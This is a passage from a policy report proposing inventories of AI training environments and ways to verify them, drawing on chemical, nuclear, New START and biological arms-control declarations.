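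Families are the most natural unit to declare if the regulator cares about what a model learned. Shen and colleagues' system, VHD-Play, starts with a mathematical problem from a known family, such as deciding how much stock to order. Ordinary software picks the numbers and computes the best possible result. A language model then writes a story, a database and tools around the problem. Shen and colleagues trained a model on three families. Its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by an average of 0.56 on new instances from those families and by 0.63 on other optimisation problems. On two groups of less similar families, it rose by 0.24 and 0.16. An inspector would learn much more from an entry listing the three families than from a list of 3,300 digests, although the model's improvement extended well beyond those families.

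But a family can contain environments at different tiers. Shen and colleagues tested a model on two versions of the same problems. In the first, the model received all the numbers and a Python tool, and returned an answer. In the second, it had to find the numbers with the tools and make a series of decisions with lasting effects. Before training, the model scored 0.962 on the first version and 0.204 on the second. Under the definitions in the second section of this report, the first version is at most tier 1 and the second is tier 3. An entry listing only "stock ordering" would not show this difference.

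The taxonomy in *Agent-World* has the same weakness. It groups environments into 20 broad categories, 50 narrower ones and over 2,000 specific labels, about one label per environment. An inspector who knows that an environment is about finance still doesn't know whether the model could move money. The broad categories would help in applying an exemption for narrow systems, which depends on how many domains a model has practised in.

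A generator together with its settings seems the best unit for an entry. Settings that change the tier should each get their own entry. The developer should keep a record of every instance an entry covers, so that the inspector can trace the general description to the actual tasks.

This works less well for a generator that can write about anything. A developer could truthfully declare "a language model that writes software environments on any subject", and the inspector would learn almost nothing. Declaring the inputs wouldn't help much either, because someone who had the 100 website names that went into Agent World Model could not work out which 1,000 scenarios came out. The entry for such a generator needs an index of the outputs, with a subject, a tier and a list of tools for each.

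### When a seed is not enough

A model that writes environments is as hard to rerun as one that simulates tools, because it may write different code each time from the same prompt. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with other models in their pipeline, the share of environments with working code rose from 86.8% to 99% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and fell to 77% with Qwen3.5. In both *DeepSeek-V3.2* and *Agent-World*, agents search the live web for the data in their environments, so the same pipeline could build a different travel database a month later.

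VHD-Play falls in between. Each record contains all the numbers that define its problem, so an inspector could solve the problem again and check the scoring. A language model generated the tools and database, and the inspector would need the original files to see them.

| Kind of generator | Declare before training | Record for each task | Can an inspector recreate the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Code, container image, settings, range of seeds | Settings and seed | Yes, with the same software |
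| Repository pipeline | Selection rules and the agent that installs packages | Repository, commit, digests of image and tests | Not reliably, so the image must survive |
| Model-written | Model, prompts, starting topics, checks and repairs | Complete files and their digest | No, so the files must survive |

Logging a digest without keeping the files would be a mistake, because nobody can work backwards from a digest to the file.

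Storage should be cheap for most generated environments. Half a megabyte seems a generous estimate for an Agent World Model environment, which has 2,000 lines of code and about 130 database records. At that size, all 1,000 would take 500 megabytes. Repository tasks are much larger. At one gigabyte each, DeepSeek's 24,667 would fill about 25 terabytes, although many images share layers that the developer needs to store only once. The developer already stores these images for training, so the extra cost comes from keeping them afterwards, and the rule would have to specify for how long.

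The delay is also small if software does the recording. Computing the digest of half a megabyte takes a few milliseconds. In the training runs by Wang and colleagues, each step used 1,024 running environments but only 64 tasks, so a step could add at most 64 tasks to the log. By comparison, Zhang and colleagues needed an average of 18 minutes to check and repair each website.

Human review would be much slower, taking one person about four working weeks to check 1,000 environments at ten minutes each. Anthropic has already created environments faster than it could check them. It would be sensible to have a named person sign the generator's entry and software sign the outputs, with people reading a sample of them.

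### Environments created during training

In some systems, the next environment depends on how well the model is doing. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Envs-FORGE*, take an existing command-line task and first measure $\hat{p}$, the share of attempts in which the current model solves it. Their software can then make the task harder, make it easier or vary it at the same difficulty. It can do each of these in depth, by changing the task itself, or in breadth, by moving to related requirements, which gives six options. The software predicts a new pass rate $\tilde{p}$ for each option and chooses the one with the highest value of

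$$F = \exp\left(-\frac{(\tilde{p} - 0.5)^2}{2 \times 0.2^2}\right)$$

This favours tasks that the model would solve about half the time, so that each group of attempts has mixed results.

Suppose a model solves the calendar task in seven of eight attempts, so $\hat{p} = 0.875$. The software assumes that making a task harder in depth lowers the pass rate by 0.25, to 0.625, which gives $F \approx 0.82$. Varying the task without changing its difficulty gives an $F$ of only 0.17, so the software requests a harder version. If a weaker model solved the task once in eight attempts, the software would request an easier version. Two developers using these different models would therefore get different environments from the same generator, settings and starting task, so a declaration also has to identify the version of the model whose results guided the generator.

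Wu and colleagues generated their 100 tasks before training began, so they could still have listed them in advance. *Agent-World* also generates tasks between rounds of training. At the start of each round, software writes new test tasks for a set of environments drawn from all 20 categories, and the current model attempts them. Another language model analyzes the failures, ranks the environments where the current model did worst and writes instructions for tasks that target its weaknesses. Software then enlarges the databases in those environments, generates the tasks and continues the training.

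These tasks can't be listed before the run because they depend on mistakes the model hasn't made yet. An environment used only for testing at the start of a round may also be used for training by the end, so its declared use would have to change during the run.

A regulator could ask for a declaration and a log instead of a complete list of environments. Before the run, the developer would declare the generator and the limits on what it may produce, including the highest tier, the network access and the maximum number of turns. During the run, the software would log each new or altered environment before the model's first attempt in it, and the training system would reject any environment that wasn't in the log. The inspector would receive the log after each round or at the end.

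Software can easily enforce some of those limits, such as blocking the network or stopping an episode after 20 turns. It would have more trouble judging what a newly written tool lets a model practise, since code that changes a row in a table looks much the same whether the row records a library loan or a bank transfer. If a generator can write arbitrary tools, it therefore seems right to assume the highest tier that its sandbox allows, unless the developer can show that the outputs stay below it. This would sometimes put a harmless environment in too high a tier. It should make little difference for systems like Agent World Model, where most environments would belong at tier 3 anyway because the system deliberately selects services where users change stored records.

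## What arms-control and safeguards declarations teach

For decades, governments have asked each other for lists of dangerous chemicals, nuclear material and missiles, and have checked the lists they receive. They also exchange lists for biological laboratories but do not check them. All four regimes have features that a regulator of training environments could copy or should avoid.

| Regime | What states declare | Threshold | How often | How others check |
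|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Listed chemicals, the plants that handle them, and large ordinary organic chemical plants | From 100 grams to 200 tonnes a year, depending on the danger | Yearly, with advance notice of some plans | Routine inspections, and challenge inspections on request |
| Nuclear safeguards | Nuclear material and the facilities that hold it | Exemptions for small amounts | Monthly for changes, with a stocktake about once a year | Measurements, seals, cameras and inspections |
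| New START (2011–2026) | Long-range missiles, bombers, launchers and deployed warheads | None | Twice a year, with notice of changes in between | Satellites and up to 18 inspections a year |
| Biological Weapons Convention | High-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks | Varies by form | Yearly | No inspections |

### Schedules and thresholds for chemicals

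The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has to ban weapons without closing the chemical industry. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty, uses three lists of chemicals called *schedules*. According to OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals*, Schedule 1 covers chemicals that are easy to use as weapons and have few peaceful uses. No country may hold more than one tonne of them at a time. Schedule 2 chemicals have more commercial uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient of some inks and a starting material for mustard gas. Schedule 3 chemicals are common in industry. One of them, triethanolamine, is found in shampoo and can be turned into another kind of mustard gas.

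A site can handle larger amounts of chemicals in less dangerous categories before it has to file a declaration. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), a series of guidance notes for companies, gives most of the declaration thresholds below. The inspection thresholds come from *Thresholds*, by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

| Category | Declare above (per year) | Inspection possible above (per year) |
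|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 grams | The same amount |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

Because the two columns differ, a government hears about many medium-sized plants that inspectors don't have to visit. The activities that count towards the threshold also vary. A site must declare Schedule 2 chemicals that it produces, processes or consumes, but according to the UK government's notes, only production counts for Schedule 3.

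The last row is the most useful for environments. These plants make nothing on the schedules, but some could switch to making weapons. The threshold is lower for plants making chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine because these elements are found in nerve agents and mustard gas. The closest equivalent in AI is a large sandbox platform. DeepSeek's system could start hosting agent training tomorrow even if it had only ever run software tests. A rule could therefore require developers to declare any platform that can run, say, 10,000 sandboxes at once, with a lower number for platforms connected to a training cluster. The inspector would then know where to look even if the developer had declared no environments there.

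The treaty also covers chemicals that aren't on its schedules. Chlorine is unscheduled because so many industries need it, but it counts as a chemical weapon if someone holds it for use as one. A rule for environments would need a similar catch-all for training setups that nobody foresaw, such as NVIDIA's single-turn exercises cut from recordings of agents. The catch-all would be harder to apply than the tiers, because an inspector would have to establish what the developer intended.

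### The gaps in Syria's declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared 41 chemical facilities at 23 sites, according to Al-Bab (2025), a blog about the Middle East. The declared chemicals left the country in 2014 for destruction, and the OPCW later verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. The OPCW had certified only the destruction of what Syria had declared, though some people on social media took the certification to mean that Syria had no chemical weapons left.

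Inspectors soon found that Syria's chemical weapons declaration was incomplete. By September 2021, Syria had amended it 17 times (Al-Bab, 2021). In 2020, the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and settle the open questions. Syria did neither, and in 2021 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended some of Syria's rights under the treaty.

The breakthrough came only after the government fell in December 2024. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) says that more than 100 locations beyond the 26 declared ones may have been involved. Inspectors have visited more than 20 locations since March 2025. They found traces of chemical warfare agents in buried barrels, and in May 2026 they reported dozens of undeclared bombs, rockets and other munitions. The new authorities also handed over boxes of documents.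 But 19 of the 26 issues that the OPCW has raised since 2014 remain open, and the OPCW still doesn't regard Syria's declaration as accurate and complete.

Syria's case supports checking declarations, because inspectors knew about serious gaps for a decade. It also shows that inspectors can do little about a gap when the inspected party won't cooperate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, linked the recent progress to the new government's cooperation, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed Over from Syria*.

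### Nuclear accounting and what Iraq left out

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks nuclear declarations much as an auditor checks a warehouse. For each period, the facility's operator and the agency compare what should be there with what they measure:

$$\text{MUF} = PB + X - Y - PE$$

Here $PB$ is the beginning stock, $X$ is what arrived or was produced, $Y$ is what left, $PE$ is the measured ending stock, and MUF stands for *material unaccounted for*. If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg, ships 45 kg and ends with 94.6 kg, its MUF is 0.4 kg.

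The agency judges such differences against a *significant quantity*, which is roughly enough material to make a bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium, and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. A missing 0.4 kg would be well below that, but measurement error at a large plant can exceed it. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements could be off by 1%, inspectors can't rule out a loss of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, from the accounts alone.

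Iraq avoided this check by leaving a programme out of its accounts. It had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared facilities. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium. Some of the weapons work had taken place at Tuwaitha, which IAEA inspectors had visited for years, in buildings that Iraq hadn't declared as nuclear facilities.

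In response, the IAEA put more effort into checking whether a state has declared everything it should (*completeness*), as well as whether the declared items are as described (*correctness*). In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that more than 140 states have since brought into force. States that adopt it also declare uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit many of these places at short notice and take swabs to look for traces of undeclared work.

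Without the protocol, the IAEA normally reports only that a state's *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful use, but with it, and after a broader evaluation, the agency can report this about *all* of the state's nuclear material. An inspector of environments should likewise state in every report whether a conclusion covers only the declared environments or all of them. This would help prevent the kind of misunderstanding that followed the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile.

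If declarations for environments were as wide as the protocol's, developers would have to declare what they need before they can train an agent: sandbox platforms, contracts with environment vendors, software that generates environments, and recordings of agents at work. A developer hiding an environment would then also have to hide the purchase, the machines and the staff behind it.

### Missiles with serial numbers

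New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. The U.S. State Department's *The New START Treaty* describes twice-yearly data exchanges and 43 types of notification for events such as missile movements and test flights. By February 2023, the two sides had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications and carried out 328 inspections.

Every missile and heavy bomber had its own number, called a *unique identifier*, which inspectors could compare with the notifications (Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, 2010). Unlike these numbers, an environment's digest is the same for every identical copy. Digests therefore work well for checking that an honest developer's records are in order, but they can't help an inspector count copies or find altered ones.

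Two other parts of the treaty transfer better. Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that each bomber counted as one warhead, even though it could carry 16 to 20. The number was arbitrary, but both sides knew how to apply it. A regulator could likewise set a rule for what counts as one environment without finding a definition that suits every case. During inspections, the host could also cover a missile's warheads as long as the inspectors could still count them. A developer could similarly hide the text of a confidential task but show the inspector the task's tools, the number of turns and the grader's inputs.

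The treaty's checks ended in stages. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing data and notifications, and the United States responded in kind, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the State Department thought Russia had probably been below the warhead limit at the end of 2022 but couldn't verify the exact number without inspections.

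New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year, but the United States never formally answered, Liang reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026). Russia said it would observe the limits anyway for as long as the United States did. On 19 November, the leaders of both countries discussed nuclear arms with China's president in Shenzhen but announced only further dialogue, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. Analysts doubted that the meeting would do much to resolve the three countries' disputes over AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026).

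When the New START declarations stopped, each side could still watch the other's missile bases by satellite. A satellite can photograph a data centre but not the environments running inside it. If one side stopped cooperating, an international inventory of environments would therefore lose more of its value than New START did.

### Biological forms that nobody checks

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and has no inspectors. Since 1987, its members have exchanged yearly forms, known as confidence-building measures, about high-security laboratories, biodefence research, vaccine production and unusual disease outbreaks. Members have promised to submit the forms but face no penalty if they don't. Fewer than half did so in any year until the early 2020s, when somewhat more than 90 of about 185 members took part.

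Filing a form was also little evidence of compliance. The Soviet Union took part in the early exchanges while it ran a huge secret weapons programme, which Russia acknowledged in 1992. A voluntary inventory of environments would probably have the same two problems. NVIDIA might fill it in carefully, but the laboratories that now publish almost nothing might leave it blank or list only their harmless environments.

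### Rules for an environment inventory

*Thresholds* are the hardest feature to copy. Suppose a regulator borrowed the tenfold gap from Schedule 2, requiring declarations above 1 million rollouts a year and allowing inspections above 10 million. Reflection, which generated over 100 million rollouts in about four weeks, would be open to inspection. The Amazon team, with about 1.24 million attempts in two weeks, would have to declare. But the coding run by Mehta and colleagues would not need to be declared, despite its large gains on Terminal-Bench, because its some 13,800 rollouts are only 1.4% of the declaration threshold.

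A small amount of a chemical can usually do only limited harm, but even a little practice can noticeably improve an already capable model, so it seems better to base the threshold mainly on the starting model. A university group training a weak model would file nothing, however many rollouts it generated, while a company training one of the strongest models would declare even short runs. The regulator would have to review the threshold regularly, because students will be able to download much stronger models in a few years. Tier 4 environments should have no threshold, since even a weak model can do damage if its actions reach real systems.

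*Timing* should follow New START more than the chemical treaty. Yearly declarations are too slow when a training run can start and finish within a week. A developer could confirm its whole inventory twice a year and send automatic notices when it adds an environment or starts a run. Some advance notice would be reasonable for tier 4. India requires chemical companies to report an additional planned activity at least five days before it begins, according to *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*, by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

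*Inspections* would have to include both routine visits and searches prompted by suspicion. Routine visits would check declared environments, and a fixed yearly quota like New START's would limit the burden. A suspicion, perhaps from a vendor's invoice or an employee's complaint, would justify a search for undeclared environments. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows any member to request a *challenge inspection* of any site in another member's territory. No member is publicly known to have requested one, probably because a request amounts to a public accusation. A domestic regulator could avoid this problem by also making some unannounced visits at random, so that a visit would not imply wrongdoing by the developer.

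The rule also needs a procedure for corrections. Some of Syria's omissions may have been unintentional, and a developer with thousands of environments will make mistakes. If every correction brought a fine, employees would have a reason to keep quiet about errors. A developer could be allowed to correct its inventory without penalty if it reported the mistake before an inspector raised it. The regulator would keep the earlier versions and investigate any developer whose corrections kept revealing high-tier environments. New START had a commission that met at least twice a year to discuss compliance questions, and a similar forum could handle disputes over tiers before they became accusations.

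### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The comparison holds best for dual use. A repository-repair environment can help build a coding assistant that a tool-only rule permits or an autonomous agent that the rule forbids, just as thiodiglycol can be used to make ink or mustard gas. Banning either would do too much damage to legitimate work, so regulators have to ask who has it and what they do with it.

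The comparison is much weaker for accounting. Plutonium that leaves one container has to go somewhere, but a developer can copy an environment without reducing the original, so no balance would reveal the copy. There is also no significant quantity for environments, because nobody can say how much practice turns a tool into an agent. Computing time is a better candidate for a balance, since a chip that spends an hour on a secret run can't spend the same hour on a declared one. (The next section considers checks of this kind.)

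Software is also easier to destroy than physical evidence. The barrels in Syria still contained traces of chemical agents when inspectors sampled them, whereas a developer can delete an environment in seconds and may leave nothing on the disk. The OPCW reports that 75 undeclared cylinders also vanished from a location in the Aleppo area, but someone had to move them, and inspectors knew they were missing because they had already heard about them. For software, the rule would have to require developers to keep records and treat destroying them as a violation in itself. Documents and interviews have helped inspectors in Syria, and contracts, emails and employees' memories would often survive the deletion of an environment.

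Software is easier to inspect in other ways. An inspector can copy an environment exactly, compute its digest in moments and run it repeatedly without using it up. By contrast, the OPCW took samples from the barrels on 11 January 2026 and gave Syria a summary of the results four months later, on 11 May.

The worst failures in these regimes also involved sovereign states. Inspectors uncovered Iraq's programme after the country lost a war, and much of Syria's after its government fell. A company is in a weaker position than a state, because a court can order a search of its offices and employees can report it to the police. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, but American law requires laboratories that handle certain dangerous pathogens to register, pass inspections and accept background checks on key staff. A national inventory of environments could be backed by similar powers.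 An international one would face many of the same obstacles as the treaties.

### Proposals to verify and register AI

Researchers who apply this experience to AI have mostly focused on computing power and finished models. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the problem much as the IAEA does. Inspectors would have to verify that declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules and that no undeclared uses exist. They conclude that states could eventually do both by combining features built into chips, devices attached to chips, and information from people.

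Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the hardware methods until much more research is done. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. They also warn that verification could expose secrets and concentrate power. Their most important reservation for a tool-only rule is that a state could verify a technical limit perfectly and still find that the limit doesn't achieve its purpose. For instance, even if an inventory were complete, a customer could turn a declared tool into an agent by adding a wrapper.

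The paper covers only the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. Like the chemical thresholds, this spares small actors, but it would also exclude some of the training that matters here. For example, the final training of Kulak's LDM-v0 used only 16 chips.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a simpler system in which developers register their most advanced models with a national government before releasing them. Each entry would include the model's size, computing power, training data, test results and security measures, and the developer would confirm or update it twice a year. Developers that failed to comply could be fined a percentage of their annual turnover. Businesses that use a model would also have to check that it was registered, which could put more pressure on developers than the fines.

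McKernon and colleagues compare their proposed model registry with existing registers, such as the European Union's for chemicals, which covers substances that a company makes or imports in amounts above one tonne a year. They want to keep the burden low, so registration would not require a licence or compliance with new safety standards. A government that already ran such a registry could add environments by linking each model's entry to the developer's inventory of them.

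The registry would have to require registration earlier, though. Registration before release would come too late to prevent accidents during training, and it would miss models that the developer never releases. If a developer kept specialist teachers like those behind Nemotron 3 Ultra private, a registry of released models would list only the final model, and an inspector would have no entry from which to trace the environments used to train its teachers.

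## Checking a declared inventory

Once a developer has filed an inventory, an inspector has to check that the entries are true and that nothing is missing. Baker and colleagues point out that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest check, because a developer with something to hide will exploit the easiest gap. Leaving an environment out of an inventory is much easier than writing a false entry that survives a test. The entries are the natural place to start, but an inspector who spent all the available time on them would leave the easier form of concealment unchecked.

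### From digests to a working environment

Suppose Example Lab, the invented developer from the sample entry, declares 2,000 environments. The inspector should wait until the lab has signed and filed the list, then choose which environments to test using random numbers that neither side controls. Otherwise, the lab could prepare the entries it expected the inspector to pick.

*The first step is to match digests.* The inspector computes the digest of each stored file and compares it with the inventory entry. Software can check the whole list. According to Huang and colleagues, the environment files that DeepSeek's sandbox platform used in one week came to about 134 terabytes. A program that processed one gigabyte per second would need about a day and a half to hash them. DeepSeek often assembles a sandbox from several layers at startup, so the inspector should match each layer separately.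 The layers' digests should stay valid because DeepSeek doesn't alter a layer after publishing it. A match proves that the lab has the declared file, but the description of that file could still be false.

*The second step is to start a sample of environments and run a scripted agent, such as CUBE's debug agent, in each* on tasks that the inspector selects. For generated environments, the inspector first recreates the tasks from their seeds or retrieves the saved files. The lab should launch the sandboxes with the software and settings it uses for training, since a copy prepared for the inspection might have different network rules.

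*The third step is to compare what happens with the entry.*

| Part of the entry | Test | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Call each tool, and compare files and records before and after | A tool listed as read-only changes a customer's record |
| Network reach | Try permitted and forbidden addresses during setup, the attempt and grading | A sandbox listed as isolated reaches a public website |
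| State | Write a file, then look for it in the next turn and the next episode | The file survives a reset that should have deleted it |
| Grader | Score a correct attempt, a failed one, and one that only claims success | A grader listed as running tests gives credit for the claim |

These tests show how the environment behaves on the day of the visit. To check whether past training used the same environment, the inspector could take some rollouts from the lab's records and replay their commands in the declared environment, which doesn't require the lab's model. If the calendar program printed one error in the rollout and a different one in the replay, the model may have trained in another version. Some differences are harmless, such as times and temporary file names, so the inspector should run each replay twice to see which parts of the output vary between identical runs.

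*The fourth step is to look for environments missing from the declared inventory.* This step needs different evidence because the first three cannot reveal undeclared environments.

### What a sample of the list can show

Testing all 2,000 environments by hand would take too long. At an hour each, even a sample of 300 would take one person seven or eight working weeks. If the list has $N$ entries, of which $K$ are false, the probability that a random sample of $n$ contains at least one false entry is

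$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-K}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

If an inspector samples entries at random, the chance of missing every false entry is the number of possible samples with no false entries divided by the number of all possible samples. If 20 of Example Lab's 2,000 entries are false, a sample of 300 has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. That chance falls to about 80% with 10 false entries and 56% with 5. With only one, it is 15%, because the sample covers 15% of the list. To have a 95% chance of finding a single false entry, the inspector would have to test 1,900 entries.

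The calculation assumes that the tests always detect a false entry. If they detect only 70% of false entries, the chance of catching at least one of the 20 falls from 96% to about 89%.

Random sampling can therefore show whether a list was compiled carelessly, but it is unlikely to find a single important lie. A lab that wanted to hide agent training behind a false entry would probably describe a tier 3 environment as tier 0 or 1, since that would draw the least attention. A sensible approach would be to test every tier 4 entry, a random sample of the rest, and the low-tier entries with the most rollouts.

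### Sampling from records outside the list

A sample of the list, however large, says nothing about omissions. To look for them, the inspector needs to sample from a source that the lab did not create by copying the inventory. Requests to create sandboxes are a good candidate. The inspector draws some requests at random, works out which environment each one used, and looks for it in the inventory. If a share $p$ of requests used undeclared environments, the probability that $n$ draws include at least one of them is

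$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p$ at 0.5%, 600 draws give a probability of about 95%.

If the inspector finds no undeclared use in 600 draws, its share is probably below 0.5%, but that can still be a lot at a large developer. One unit of DeepSeek's platform creates about 3 million sandboxes a day, and 0.5% of that is 15,000. The coding run by Mehta and colleagues had about 13,800 rollouts. If each rollout used one sandbox and the run was spread over a week on such a unit, it would account for about 0.07% of the unit's sandboxes that week. An inspector making 600 draws would find the run only about a third of the time, and would need roughly 4,600 draws for a 95% chance.

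Better records would make most of this sampling unnecessary. If the log includes the digest of every layer, software can compare all the requests with the inventory, and people need only examine the mismatches. DeepSeek's gateway keeps no state for individual sandboxes, according to Huang and colleagues, so a regulator would have to require a lasting log. The inspector would also have to check that the log is complete. Another DeepSeek component regularly counts the running sandboxes by user, task and type, and those counts could reveal gaps in the log. DeepSeek sends some of the work to rented cloud machines when its own are more than 80% busy, so the cloud company's bills would provide a partial check from outside.

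A sample of requests over-represents environments the developer uses heavily. To find rarely used ones, the inspector could sample the stored task files instead, giving each file the same chance of selection. Neither source covers training with simulated tools, which may not need a sandbox. For that, the inspector could sample the rollouts used in weight updates and trace each back to an environment.

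### An estimate from two overlapping lists

Two incomplete lists can also suggest how many environments are missing from both. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. They mark and release some animals, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose another invented developer declares 1,900 environments. From vendors' invoices and sandbox records, the inspector compiles a separate list of 400, and 360 of these are also in the inventory. The inventory therefore includes 90% of the second list. If it also includes 90% of all the developer's environments, the total is

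$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{1{,}900 \times 400}{360} \approx 2{,}111$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the lengths of the lists and $m$ is the number of environments on both. The developer would have left out about 211 environments. The inspector can already name 40 of them, and the other 171 or so are on neither list. Chance alone could put the total about 60 higher or lower.

The estimate assumes the lists are independent, meaning that an environment on one is neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Honest mistakes may come close to this, since someone who forgets to file an entry doesn't usually also erase an invoice. But a developer that hides environments on purpose will try to keep them off both lists. If it had 300 more on a separate system that produced none of the inspector's records, the formula would still give 2,111. A developer that knew which records the inspector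 would use could also declare everything in them. All 400 would then match, and the estimate would be 1,900 however many environments it had hidden.

Missed matches raise the estimate instead. If changed file formats caused the inspector to miss 36 of the 360 matches, the estimate would rise to about 2,346, and an honest developer would seem to have left out far more than it had. The calculation can help an inspector decide whether to look further, but it shouldn't be the basis for a penalty.

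### Checking the declared training

An inventory also states which models trained in each environment. Earlier sections relied on the developer's own logs for this, but researchers have proposed several ways to check such claims with less trust in the developer. The most detailed survey is a working paper by Baker and colleagues, which RAND, an American research organisation, published before peer review. It describes six layers of verification: security features inside AI chips, devices that record the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence work.

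One of the main technical checks is to rerun part of the training. The developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. The inspector picks two successive checkpoints at random and repeats the training between them, using the declared code and data on computers that both sides trust. The result should be close to the second checkpoint but may not be identical, because the hardware adds some randomness.

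A close match isn't enough, since a developer might construct a record that passes the test without having done the declared training. One defence is to put the training data in a random order the developer can't choose, which rules out any deception that depends on a carefully arranged sequence. But this doesn't work for data generated during reinforcement learning. The model generates each batch of rollouts with weights updated on the previous batch, so there is no finished dataset to shuffle. Baker and colleagues suggest checking instead that the developer didn't generate the data in a way that would help it deceive, but they don't have a tested method for this.

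An inspector could at least check an agent-training rollout in pieces. Rerunning the stored checkpoint should reproduce the model's words, rerunning the declared environment should reproduce the replies, and the rollouts and rewards together should reproduce the weight update. Baker and colleagues think a model's output can be reproduced exactly if the developer records the random seeds, keeps the same inputs grouped together and uses suitable arithmetic. Success would show that the record is consistent, but not that the developer had handed over every rollout.

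*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that rerunning part of the work and analysing the code are likely to be effective ways to check that a developer follows a declared *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. It is less optimistic about finding undeclared training, because a developer could split a large run across several smaller sites, and a government might obscure the difference between training a model and using it.

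### Training records made by hardware

A second approach is to have hardware record the training as it happens. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes enclosing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a small additional processor. This processor would monitor the data entering and leaving the chip and sign "receipts" for the work. Other processors could combine the receipts into a record of how a model's weights were produced, including digests of its training data. To protect secrets, the processors could report only a conclusion, such as that a training run stayed below a certain amount of computation.

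Petrie and colleagues say that receipts might in principle show whether a model was trained with reinforcement learning, but doubt that this alone would be very useful. Under a tool-only rule, it would not distinguish training for agents from training for single-answer maths. Digests of the rollouts would help more. If a receipt contained one for each batch, an inspector could ask to see the rollouts and find out which environments they came from. A developer that had trained on an undeclared environment could not explain its receipt.

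DeepSeek runs its sandboxes on machines with ordinary processors, separate from the servers where it trains the model. A device attached to an AI chip would so record the tokens of a tool's reply but not the program that produced it. Proving where the reply came from would require the sandbox platform to sign its records too.

*Compute accounting* offers a way to look for work that has no receipt. The inspector adds up the chip time that the declared work should have taken and compares it with the time that was available. In one version, the time explained by a declared run is

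$$\text{chip-hours} = \frac{\text{declared operations}}{\text{peak operations per hour} \times \text{utilisation}}$$

Utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves, is the hard part to estimate. Baker and colleagues report that it can vary from below 1% to around 90%. It may be especially hard to estimate for agent training, because a few slow episodes can delay the rest.

Even a small error in compute accounting leaves room for a lot of agent training. A cluster of 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, so a 1% error is 72,000 chip-hours. The final training of Kulak's LDM-v0 took about 2,300 chip-hours, so 31 such runs would fit within that error. Compute accounting might therefore reveal the secret training of a very large model, but it would probably miss a short run that can make an existing model a better agent.

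The table gives the state of each method in 2025, when Baker, Petrie and their colleagues wrote.

| Method | What it could add | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning part of the training | Evidence that the declared data produced the declared weights | Limited experiments; no complete answer for reinforcement learning |
| Signed records from a chip's own security features | The code and data that produced a model | A limited version existed, but similar features had often proved breakable |
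| Receipts from an added processor | Digests of rollouts, and perhaps the use of reinforcement learning | A rough design with open technical problems |
| Compute accounting with sensors | A limit on unexplained chip time | Partial methods with large margins of error |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Environments that staff know about | Ready to use, but of uncertain reliability |

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their hardware is possible, but they are not confident that all of its proposed uses are practical. They expect early versions to need occasional physical inspections. A regulator that wanted to start checking inventories soon would have to rely mainly on records and people.

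Employees may be the best source on what an inventory omits. Baker and colleagues suggest that a developer should regularly send relevant employees to an office that the inspector controls, where they could speak privately. Every visit would last the same time, so that a long visit couldn't identify a whistleblower. Employees could also see the declarations about their own work, so the inspector could show an engineer the inventory entries for their team and ask what was missing. Many people could know the answer, since the papers on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini list between 287 and 1,254 contributors. That number may fall as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

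### What would still escape

An inspector using all of these checks could still miss training on undeclared computers. Sandbox logs, network tests and chip sensors only cover the places the inspector knows to check. Buying or renting the computers leaves records elsewhere, but the chips for a small run could pass as an ordinary purchase.

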